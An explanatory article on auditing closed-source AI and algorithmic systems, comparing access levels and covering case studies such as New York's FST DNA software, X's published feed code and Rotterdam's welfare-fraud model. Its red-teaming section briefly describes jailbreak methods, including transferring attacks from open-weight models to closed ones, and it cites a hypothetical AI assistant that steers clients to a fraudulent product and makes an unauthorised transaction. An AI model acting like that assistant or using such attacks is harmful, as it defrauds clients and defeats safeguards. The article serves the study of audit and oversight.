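# Auditing closed-source AI systems, and why reading the source code does not settle how they behave

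## What is an AI audit, and what does an auditor get to see?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against a claim, a standard or a law. The auditor is someone other than the people who built the system. An auditor might check whether a program that ranks job applicants favours men, or whether a new chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon. Many AI systems are closed-source, meaning their developers keep the code, the training data or the trained model private. An auditor of such a system sees only what the developer offers or what a law compels it to hand over.

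An audit involves more than running tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which yields an observation about behaviour under particular conditions, from an audit, in which the auditor must judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim and say where that judgement stops applying. Suppose a company claims that its image classifier keeps a certain minimum accuracy when pictures contain a given amount of random noise. The test is to feed it noisy pictures. The auditor asks whether the noise matched the claim and whether the accuracy held, and does not extend a good result to fog or blur.

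Developers also test their own systems, usually with more effort and much deeper access than any outsider has. But they have a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a product is safe enough also profits from releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing, which came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the aviation regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

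A benchmark, unlike an audit, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Both are the same for every model, which makes models easy to compare but also gives companies a score to aim for. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly in the emissions test but not on the road. Scores can mislead even when no one cheats. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. An auditor may use a benchmark score as evidence, but still has to state which claim it supports.

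The closest familiar counterpart to an AI audit is the financial audit, in which outsiders read confidential records and publish an opinion that other people can rely on. Brundage and colleagues compare a developer's "system card", its published account of a model's properties and risks, to a company's financial statements. They also note that financial auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", while much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. The analogy is also limited because accounts mostly describe what a company has already done, but people usually consult an AI audit to learn what a system will do.

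### A loan-scoring system, from code to decision

Take an invented case. A software company builds a system that predicts whether people will repay loans, and sells it to a bank.

A company's programmers begin by writing **source code**, the instructions that train a model, run it and connect it to other software. In a lending system, the code specifies how to read a loan application, what kind of model to use and how to correct the model when it makes mistakes. The company may treat all of this as a trade secret.

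The next item is the training data, which might be 400,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and late payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The company has reason to keep these records private, because they contain borrowers' financial details and a competitor would want them.

Training turns the data into **weights**, the numbers that determine the model's output for each input. In the simplest kind of model the code contains a formula such as

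risk score = w₁ × debt + w₂ × late payments + w₃ × income

and leaves the three w's blank. Training starts from arbitrary values. It computes a prediction for a batch of past loans, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller, over and over. No programmer ever decides what a late payment should cost an applicant. As Bengio and colleagues explain, this is the break with ordinary software: the model picks up its task from data and not from hand-written instructions.

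A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, computes very many such sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function to each result before passing it on, so the effect of one late payment can depend on everything else in the application. The trained network is the **model**. Anyone who copies its weights has most of what the company sells, so companies often guard the weights more closely than anything else.

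The bank uses more than a model to decide who gets a loan. It sets a cut-off, perhaps refusing anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 8%. It also bars lending to minors, draws data from a credit bureau and lets loan officers overrule the result. The **system** is the model plus everything around it, including filters, tools, other software and, in a chatbot, the standing instructions or "prompts" that the operator supplies. The bank may hide its cut-off so that applicants cannot aim for it. The bank may never have seen the weights, and the software company may not know the cut-off, so an auditor who wants to examine the whole system has to ask both.

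### Two meanings of "black box"

People who call a system like this a black box may mean that it is proprietary or that it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes these two meanings in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

A model can be secret or unreadable without being both. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the workings private. Rudin reports that a model of three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. So the task does not require an unreadable model, and the obstacle to checking COMPAS is at least in large part its owner's choice. Developers have published the weights of models such as Llama and DeepSeek for anyone to download, but nobody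 can tell from reading the weights what the model will do with a given request.

Giving an auditor full access does not solve the second problem, because the owner has it too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* gives one reason. Each component of an ordinary program has a clear purpose, but the units of a neural network do not match single concepts, and information is spread across them in overlapping patterns. If the loan-software company gave an auditor everything, including a file of five million weights, the auditor would be in the same position as the company's own engineers. Both could run and measure the model as often as they liked, but neither could write down the rules it uses to score people.

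Rudin's own answer is to stop building such models where the stakes are high. Rudin finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as loan records. If the bank used a ten-line scorecard, publishing it would settle a great deal, because anyone could work out an applicant's score by hand. This is a serious option for lending, and a reason not to assume that every secret algorithm is hard to understand. Nobody yet knows how to build chatbots and other general-purpose models in such a short form.

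### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added a fourth, "outside-the-box". They use "black-box" to describe how much the auditor can see, regardless of why access is limited.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Submits invented applications and notes which ones the system approves |
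| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or a model's reasoning text | Also sees the predicted chance of default behind each answer |
| White-box | The same, plus the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for an input), with freedom to experiment on them | Also traces what changes inside the model when only the postcode changes |
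| Outside-the-box | Material about the system: source code, training data, documents, logs, staff | Reads the training code and the past loans, and interviews whoever chose the cut-off |

The first three rows build on each other, but the last, which includes source code, is separate. An auditor who has only the source code cannot score even one test application, because the code needs the weights to produce a score. According to Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques each kind of access permits, outside-the-box access alone does not let an auditor run even a standard test set.

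Other papers define white-, grey- and black-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, and treats logs and hidden prompts as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues classify reasoning text as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. A reader of a "grey-box audit" therefore still needs a list of what the developer provided. Charnock and colleagues add that, besides access to the model, an evaluator needs information about it and time, which in their survey ranges from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days.

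How much access an auditor gets depends mainly on their relationship to the developer. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's internal teams usually have white-box access, along with the training pipeline and datasets. Outside evaluators under contract typically have grey-box access, while academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users have black-box access to the released product. Brundage and colleagues, however, say that contracted evaluators at the leading AI companies often get only black-box access, on terms that the developer sets.

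Regulators' level of access is the hardest to classify. Vadlamani and colleagues say they have grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun say black-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have in mind a regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can search its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. The regulator must infer the cause from the harmful outputs and further queries, and so has less confidence in its conclusions. A bank that buys its loan-scoring model from another company is in the same position as the firm, because it answers to customers for a model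 it cannot inspect.

### What people ask of an audit

How much these limits matter depends on what the audit is meant to establish. Some audits cover only procedure, meaning whether the company carried out the checks it says it did and whether anyone senior read the results. An auditor can establish that from documents and interviews without needing to understand the model.

An auditor can often detect unequal treatment from a list of decisions, without seeing any code. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. If the same rule is applied to lending, and the bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, and the bank fails. People then argue about which test to use. The news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS tool wrongly flagged Black defendants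 as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand.

Accuracy takes longer to check because the auditor has to compare predictions with what happened. Loans run for years, and the auditor can't observe whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

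With general-purpose models, auditors also look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. One successful break-in proves that the capability exists, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the evaluator prompted the model badly. Hidden tendencies are even harder to establish. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that slants its answers to suit the user's politics. An auditor can collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do this, but can never test most of the possible conversations.

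Some of these questions concern the past, and others the future. The approval ratio describes loans that the bank has already granted or refused. A regulator deciding whether to let the bank keep using the system needs to know how it will treat future applicants, who may apply in a recession or after the software company has retrained the model.

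## What does the source code of a learned system reveal?

Suppose a regulator wants to know how the bank will treat future applicants, and the software company hands over its source code. In a much reduced version of the lending system, the lines that decide on an application might compute

approval score = w₁ × income + w₂ × postcode + b

and approve the loan if the score is above zero. Let income be 1 for anyone who earns more than a set amount and 0 for anyone else. Let postcode be 1 for people in one particular district and 0 for people elsewhere. Training fixes the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b.

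If an applicant earns enough and lives in the district, both inputs are 1. With weights of 2 and 0, and b = −1, the score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the bank approves the loan. If the second weight is −3 instead, the score is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and the bank refuses. The two models have identical code, but the first ignores postcodes, while the second refuses everyone in the district, however much they earn.

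The regulator can tell from these lines that only income and postcode affect the score, so the model can't lower anyone's score directly because of their age. But whether it gives people lower scores for living in a particular district depends on numbers in a separate file.

If the company also hands over records of its past loans, the regulator could run the training code and try to reproduce those numbers, but the result may be a different model. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that one training procedure can produce vastly different models, depending on the data and the model's starting values. The data alone would not be enough either, since the same dataset can produce both a discriminatory hiring model and a fair one.

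### DNA software with an undisclosed step

In a conventional program, people write the decision rule, so a careful reader can find it. One example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed in 2010 to interpret mixed DNA, such as a swab from a gun that several people have handled. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigators used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years the office refused to let defence experts examine it, even on condition of secrecy.

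FST reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

The top line is the probability of the DNA evidence E if the suspect contributed to the sample (Hp, the prosecution's hypothesis). The bottom line is the probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not (Hd, the defence's hypothesis). A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect and a ratio below 1 counts in their favour. FST was supposed to calculate a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiply the ratios together.

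The code became public through the case of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors charged with gun possession after police found two pistols in socks beside a refrigerator. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, FST produced a figure of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 the judge in Johnson's case became the first to order the lab to give the code to the defence.

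The defence's experts found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it adds up the frequencies of the observed DNA variants in each of four reference populations, and if the total reaches 97% in any of them, it deletes that locus from the calculation. The lab had described a method without this step in sworn testimony and published papers. It had apparently added the step in 2011, when it took FST offline for repairs within weeks of first using it. The lab never told the state commission that had approved the tool. One of the lab's assistant directors later swore that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

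Running FST and looking at the results would probably not have revealed this step. Matthews and colleagues explain that experts generally think a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, even when the tester knows whose DNA is in the sample. A ratio computed from thirteen loci also looks much like one computed from fifteen. The Champion (2018), a magazine for defence lawyers, compares reading source code to seeing a house's blueprints instead of only walking through the house, and the comparison is fair for FST.

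Reading the code did not show how often the function mattered, so Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 DNA mixtures from the lab's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, making 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people, but only five results changed from a correct exclusion to a false inclusion, and four changed in the opposite direction. The code review proved that the lab had misdescribed its method, but experiments were needed to show that the practical effect was real and modest.

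### The case against relying on disclosure

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. This is the best-known argument against treating published code as the remedy for secret automated decisions.

Reading the source code is insufficient partly because, as with the two lending models, a learned system's code contains the method of learning but not the rule the system learned. Kroll and colleagues give other reasons that also apply to hand-written programs. Experts sometimes miss errors. The Heartbleed flaw, a common type of programming error that endangered most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial bug-finding tools missed it too. A program's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings, such as the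 time of day or the version of other software it calls on.

Source code also does not reveal how a program was used. The US State Department holds a lottery for some of its visas. If it published the code that assigns each entrant a random number, everyone could confirm that the method was fair, but they could not tell whether an official had run the program once or had run it fifty times and kept the result in which a friend won. If a company keeps changing its system, the version that outsiders are studying may also be out of date.

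The claim that disclosure is unnecessary rests on techniques for proving facts about a program while keeping the program secret. A tax agency, for example, has good reason to hide how it picks returns to audit, because tax cheats would adapt. Instead of publishing its rule, the agency could irreversibly commit to it before any returns arrive, then prove cryptographically that it applied that rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this property "procedural regularity", and they are clear that it does not make the rule a good one. A bank could prove that it had applied the weights 2 and −3 to every applicant, whether or not those weights were good ones.

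FST is a useful test of this half of the argument. From June 2011 the lab seems to have run the same modified program in every case, so a proof of regularity would have succeeded without revealing the undisclosed step. An attempt to prove that the program matched its published description would have failed and exposed the problem. But somebody would have had to write that description precisely enough for a computer to check, and Kroll and colleagues stress that such tools work far better when designers plan for them from the start. Nobody had designed the finished program in the Johnson case for outside scrutiny, so reading the code was the practical option for the defence.

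### What Rice's theorem rules out

Kroll and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

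No checker can determine, for every lending program, whether it ever refuses anyone. If one could, we could also use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write a lending program that runs P and then refuses the applicant. This program refuses someone if and only if P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. But Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every P.

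The theorem concerns only procedures that must work on all programs, so people can still establish facts about a particular program by analysing it. For example, anyone can see that a program which rejects all loans over €1,000 will refuse some applicants. The theorem also allows for a checker that handles most programs and returns no answer for the rest. Kroll and colleagues report that engineers use such methods to make sure that guidance software for aircraft and rockets never crashes, and that researchers have verified whole operating systems. Good design makes proof much easier, but they overstate the case when they write that observers can never be certain of a property unless the designers built the system to guarantee it, because some programs are simple enough to check anyway.

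The theorem also doesn't explain why a learned system is harder to audit than FST, because it applies equally to hand-written programs. If anything, a neural network of fixed size is easier to audit in theory. It performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops, and it can receive only a finite number of inputs, so somebody could try them all. In practice there are far too many to try, and working out the behaviour from the weights is also hard.

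### X's recommendation code

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its "For You" feed several times, and each release has let outsiders see somewhat different things.

Twitter first released code for its feed in March 2023. Cen and colleagues describe the release as roughly an untrained model, with the structure of a system but not the learned numbers. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, listed key parameters, model weights and the data among the missing parts. The release did show that half the posts in the feed came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. It also included the values the company assigned to different reactions. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm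 isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", also carried a high value, so users could improve their feeds by giving more of it. The company had already changed the file of values once by the time the institute wrote.

In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish "all code used to determine" which posts and advertisements people see, and to repeat this every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The release on 20 January described a new system. At its centre is a neural network called Phoenix, adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. For each post, Phoenix predicts how likely a given user is to like it, reply to it and so on. The system then combines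 the predictions:

score = c₁ × P(like) + c₂ × P(reply) + c₃ × P(share) + …

X's engineers choose the c's, the values of the different reactions. The probabilities come out of Phoenix and depend on its weights.

X removed the reaction values from the January release, citing "security reasons", and published no trained model or training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". The computer scientist John Thickstun called the release "redacted" and said nobody could use it for auditing. Outsiders could learn some details from the code, such as a filter that removes posts more than a day old, but it provided no basis for the confident advice people posted on how to go viral.

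A larger update followed on 15 May, almost four months later. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted more than 18,000 added lines and described the January version as readable but impossible to run. In the notes that accompany the code, in *x-algorithm*, xAI states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". This simplifies the system for engineers, but it also means that most of what a reviewer might have read in the 2023 code has moved into the weights.

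In July Musk went further and promised to publish X's entire codebase once staff had checked it for security holes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that he would also invite outsiders to verify that the running system matches the published code. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) observed that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

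The next release, on 13 August, was much more informative. It included the reaction values that X actually uses and the filters that decide whether a post may appear. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports from these values that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as liking it, and lists Phoenix among the published items. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), says more specifically that X published the network's architecture but not its trained numbers. The xAI page on the code-sharing site GitHub records a further update on 10 September.

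Even with the true reaction values, an outsider can't work out which posts will do well. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.1% chance that they will copy its link. If a like is worth 1 and a copied link 40, the like contributes 0.1 to the score and the copied link 0.04. For another post, the copied link could contribute more. The values are public, but the probabilities come from a network that outsiders cannot run in its trained form.

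This matters most for the most common accusation against X, that it promotes its owner's politics. A reviewer can search the code for a rule that does so, but finding none would not settle the matter, because the weights that X has not published could still favour some authors over others. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from a German media research institute, quotes an assessment that no such rule is needed. On this account, Phoenix has learned that anger keeps people on the platform, and right-wing populists provoke a lot of it, so an aim that looks neutral produces a slant. This mechanism is plausible, but the published code can neither confirm nor refute it.

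The better evidence on the feed's politics came from an experiment on users. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 people in which switching on the "For You" feed appeared to shift users' opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Even a complete copy of the code and weights would not have shown this effect on people.

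### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders seldom get all of a learned system's code, trained model file and training data, but reporters obtained them for a system used in Rotterdam. The Dutch city had used the model to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud and to help choose whom to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation of it in 2023.

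They could have reached some of their findings from the code alone, or even from a list of the variables it used. The model took in more than 300 facts about each person, including age, sex and command of Dutch. Anyone who thinks a city should not use such facts to decide whom to suspect has grounds to object before running the model.

But a list of inputs does not show whether each one raises or lowers the score. The model consisted of hundreds of decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions, and the effect of any one fact could depend on the answers to many others. To measure these effects, the reporters ran the model on invented people and changed their characteristics. Scores tended to rise for women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. The code alone would have shown that the model used a person's sex, but not that women tended to score higher. The training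 data also mattered, because it consisted of people whom the city had investigated in the past. If caseworkers had picked those people unevenly, the model could have learned from that imbalance, and neither the code nor the model file would show it.

### What code review is good for

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report this, call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable if "performance" means how often a learned model is right, since nobody can determine an error rate by reading the training code. But auditors also have other questions, and for some of them the code is the best evidence available.

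Source code can reveal a system's training objective. In a lending system, this includes a formula for how bad each kind of mistake is. It might treat an unpaid loan as ten times worse than turning away someone who would have repaid. A person chose that number, and an auditor can ask them to defend it. X's published code shows that its system ranks posts by predicted reactions, and people can criticise that aim without knowing any of the weights. Cen and colleagues write that having to disclose and justify an objective may lead developers to choose it more carefully.

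The code also shows what information a model can use. If the program discards an applicant's sex before the model receives the application, no set of weights can make the score depend on that entry. This holds for every possible applicant, which no amount of testing could guarantee. But the model may still infer sex from occupation or shopping habits, and a reviewer would have to follow the data through the whole program to be sure that the entry doesn't reach the model some other way.

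Source code also reveals the rules that programmers still write by hand, such as the bank's ban on lending to minors, X's age limit on posts and FST's 97% threshold. These rules can override the model. An auditor who studied only the lending model might report that it gives some 17-year-olds excellent scores, and miss the line of code that rejects all minors.

A reviewer can also check whether the program records which version of the model made a decision, what inputs it received and whether a loan officer overruled it. Without these records, nobody can later reconstruct why the bank turned a particular person down. Kroll and colleagues caution that a log is an ordinary file that someone can rewrite afterwards, so the reviewer should also check who has permission to change it.

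Security faults are a traditional target of code review, but they are also where a clean result deserves the least trust. Besides Heartbleed, Kroll and colleagues mention a back door that went unnoticed for years in Juniper's network security equipment, despite extensive expert review. There is even a contest for writing programs that look innocent to other programmers but secretly do something malicious, such as miscounting votes. A reviewer can establish that a fault exists by finding it, but finding none is only moderate evidence that there are none.

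Developers have a reason to resist these requests. Cen and colleagues compared four things an auditor might ask for: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. They judged the training procedure the most likely to give away trade secrets, although it reveals little about how the trained model behaves. An auditor who needs only the list of inputs, the objective and the hand-written rules could reasonably ask for those parts without the rest of the training code.

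Code review can also make testing more efficient, though less so for learned systems. Suppose a hand-written lending program treats loans above and below €50,000 differently and makes no other distinction. An auditor who has read the code can test one loan on each side of the line and infer the result for all the others. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining code review with testing. In a neural network, the code puts every application through the same sequence of calculations. Any sharp change in how the model treats people, at €50,000 or at some odd combination of age and debt, comes from the weights, so an auditor who has read all the code still has to guess where to test.

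## What can an auditor learn from outputs alone, and what does more access add?

An auditor without the source code or weights can still send applications to the lending system and see which ones it approves. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that every publicly known voluntary outside audit of a leading AI model had relied on this kind of black-box access. Auditors who work from outputs have four main methods, which differ mostly in where the inputs come from.

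### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in one detail and checks whether the outputs differ. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested language models. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

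In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that person should get a phone interview.

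Most pairs reveal nothing about race, because the model gives both candidates the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, split 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the imbalance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, b and c:

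χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would turn up about one time in twenty. Here the value is about 186.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. None repeated the 2023 model's pattern, so an employer who relied on an audit of that model would have been wrong about all of its successors.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to lending. They started with 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They matched each application's neighbourhood to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with similar income. They then gave four small language models two versions of each application, which differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and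 percentage of minority residents. The incomes matched closely but not exactly, so income could explain a little of any gap between the models' responses to the two versions.

Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications but 34.0% of the versions set in white neighbourhoods. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably shrink the gaps and sometimes widened them.

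The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. Applicants have to deal with those reasons before they reapply, so a longer list puts an extra burden on them. An auditor who recorded only approvals and refusals would have cleared this model.

Llama-3.1-8B also appears in the hiring audit, where it favoured Black names more than any other model did. Two competent audits therefore found opposite biases in the same model. They used different tasks and signalled race differently, by name in the hiring audit and by a neighbourhood statistic in the other. Neither result justifies a general statement that the model is biased for or against Black people.

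Even within one task, the auditor's choices can affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that a language model's answers depend on the wording and format of a question and, when it compares two candidates, on which one comes first. It cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, who found that ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects they wanted to measure. An auditor can reduce this problem by swapping the order of the candidates and repeating the test in several wordings.

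### Automated accounts

Auditors can study a social media feed by creating automated accounts, known as "sock puppets", that behave like users, and recording what the platform shows them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes this as a way to reproduce a user's experience while controlling for other factors. With real users, it is hard to separate the algorithm's effects from those of people's own clicks. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) names the absence of real users' activity as the method's main benefit.

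*Empire Amplifier* (2026) used automated accounts to study YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. Each account ran in a Firefox browser set to Kyrgyz, on a computer inside the country. A program opened the homepage, searched, chose videos and watched them. It saved every recommendation on the homepage, in the search results, in the sidebar and through autoplay. The researchers used each account only once, so that one run could not influence the next.

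It is hard to make a test account look like a particular kind of user to the system being audited. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 TikTok accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25 with particular political leanings. In a pilot, the accounts only watched left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, which was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations noticeably political. The researchers discovered this by checking whether each account's feed matched its intended leaning. Without this check, they might have concluded that TikTok treats left and right alike, when its algorithm had not yet distinguished between the accounts. They also had to collect recommendations without playing the videos, since playing one could change later recommendations.

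Auditors can use sock puppet accounts to learn things about X's feed that its published code doesn't reveal. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a 2021 audit in which Bandy and Diakopoulos built accounts to resemble members of different communities on Twitter. The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more from niche partisan sources and less from bipartisan ones. But this result is established only for the simulated users. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) point out in *Fade to grey* that YouTube's recommender uses thousands of features and that automated accounts exercise only a fraction of them, so a person with ten years of viewing history may see something quite different from what a sock puppet sees.

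### Past decisions

Auditors can study decisions the system has already made about real people instead of inventing fictitious ones. US lenders, for example, have to report the outcomes of mortgage applications. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the 2023 reports cover about ten million home loan applications. For standard home-purchase loans, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants.

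Measured by refusal rates, the lenders turned down Black applicants almost three times as often. If an auditor instead applies the four-fifths rule and counts everyone the lenders did not refuse as approved, the approval rates are 83.4% and 94.2%. Their ratio is 0.89, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the lenders pass. Even with full access to the system, the auditor has to choose a measure and defend it.

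Next the auditor must ask whether the groups differed in ways that could justify the gap. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which the disparities persisted after accounting for credit score, income, debt, loan size and the loan's share of the home's value. That makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the records may still lack something that lenders considered. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor wrote both applications and knows what differs between them. However, a paired test may measure how a system treats kinds of people who are rare in reality, while past decisions involve real applicants in their real proportions.

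Records of decisions also leave out anyone who never applied. If women in some district don't apply because they have heard that the bank turns them down, the bank's files will not include them. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a job market in which 63% of one gender applied and 23% of the other, so an auditor who studied only the applicants would have seen an unrepresentative sample of job seekers.

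### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, the auditor searches for failures, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with a crime. The auditor can write these prompts by hand or use a program that generates many variations, keeps the ones that come closest to succeeding and varies those again. The auditor can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

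Red-teaming is a search for a worst case, whereas the loan statistics are averages. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write down both kinds of requirement. A rule about average treatment might be

| average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 2 | ≤ η

where f(x) is the system's output for a person x, and η is the largest gap the rule allows. A rule about the worst case might be

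maximum of ℓ(f(x), x) over all x in S ≤ η

where ℓ measures how harmful an output is and S is the set of inputs the rule covers.

An auditor can use a random sample of outputs to estimate how a system behaves on average and how far off that estimate is likely to be. The sample is much weaker evidence about the system's worst behavior, because an untested input could produce something worse than anything the auditor has found. This explains much of the disagreement about black-box audits, because people tend to find outputs sufficient if they have averages in mind but not if they worry about worst cases.

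An auditor with the weights can search for bad cases more efficiently. A program can calculate which small change to an input would push the model hardest towards failure, rather than trying changes and seeing what happens. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks are slow approximations of this calculation. Some of the prompts the calculation produces look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

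### Is finding harm enough?

Casper and colleagues make five criticisms of black-box audits. They argue that the results generalise poorly to untested inputs, the auditor cannot examine a system's components separately, the tests can mislead, explanations drawn from outputs are unreliable, and the findings give little help in fixing problems. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, answered each criticism in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe.

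O'Neil accepts three of the five as facts but denies that they are flaws. An auditor who sees only the lending system's final answer cannot tell whether the model or the bank's cut-off caused a refusal, but O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave finding out where to whoever repairs it. O'Neil would keep the two jobs separate because auditors who are also paid for repairs have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they can fix. O'Neil also thinks the explanations people give for algorithms are "almost always nonsense", so auditors should stop asking how a system thinks and measure whether it harms anyone.

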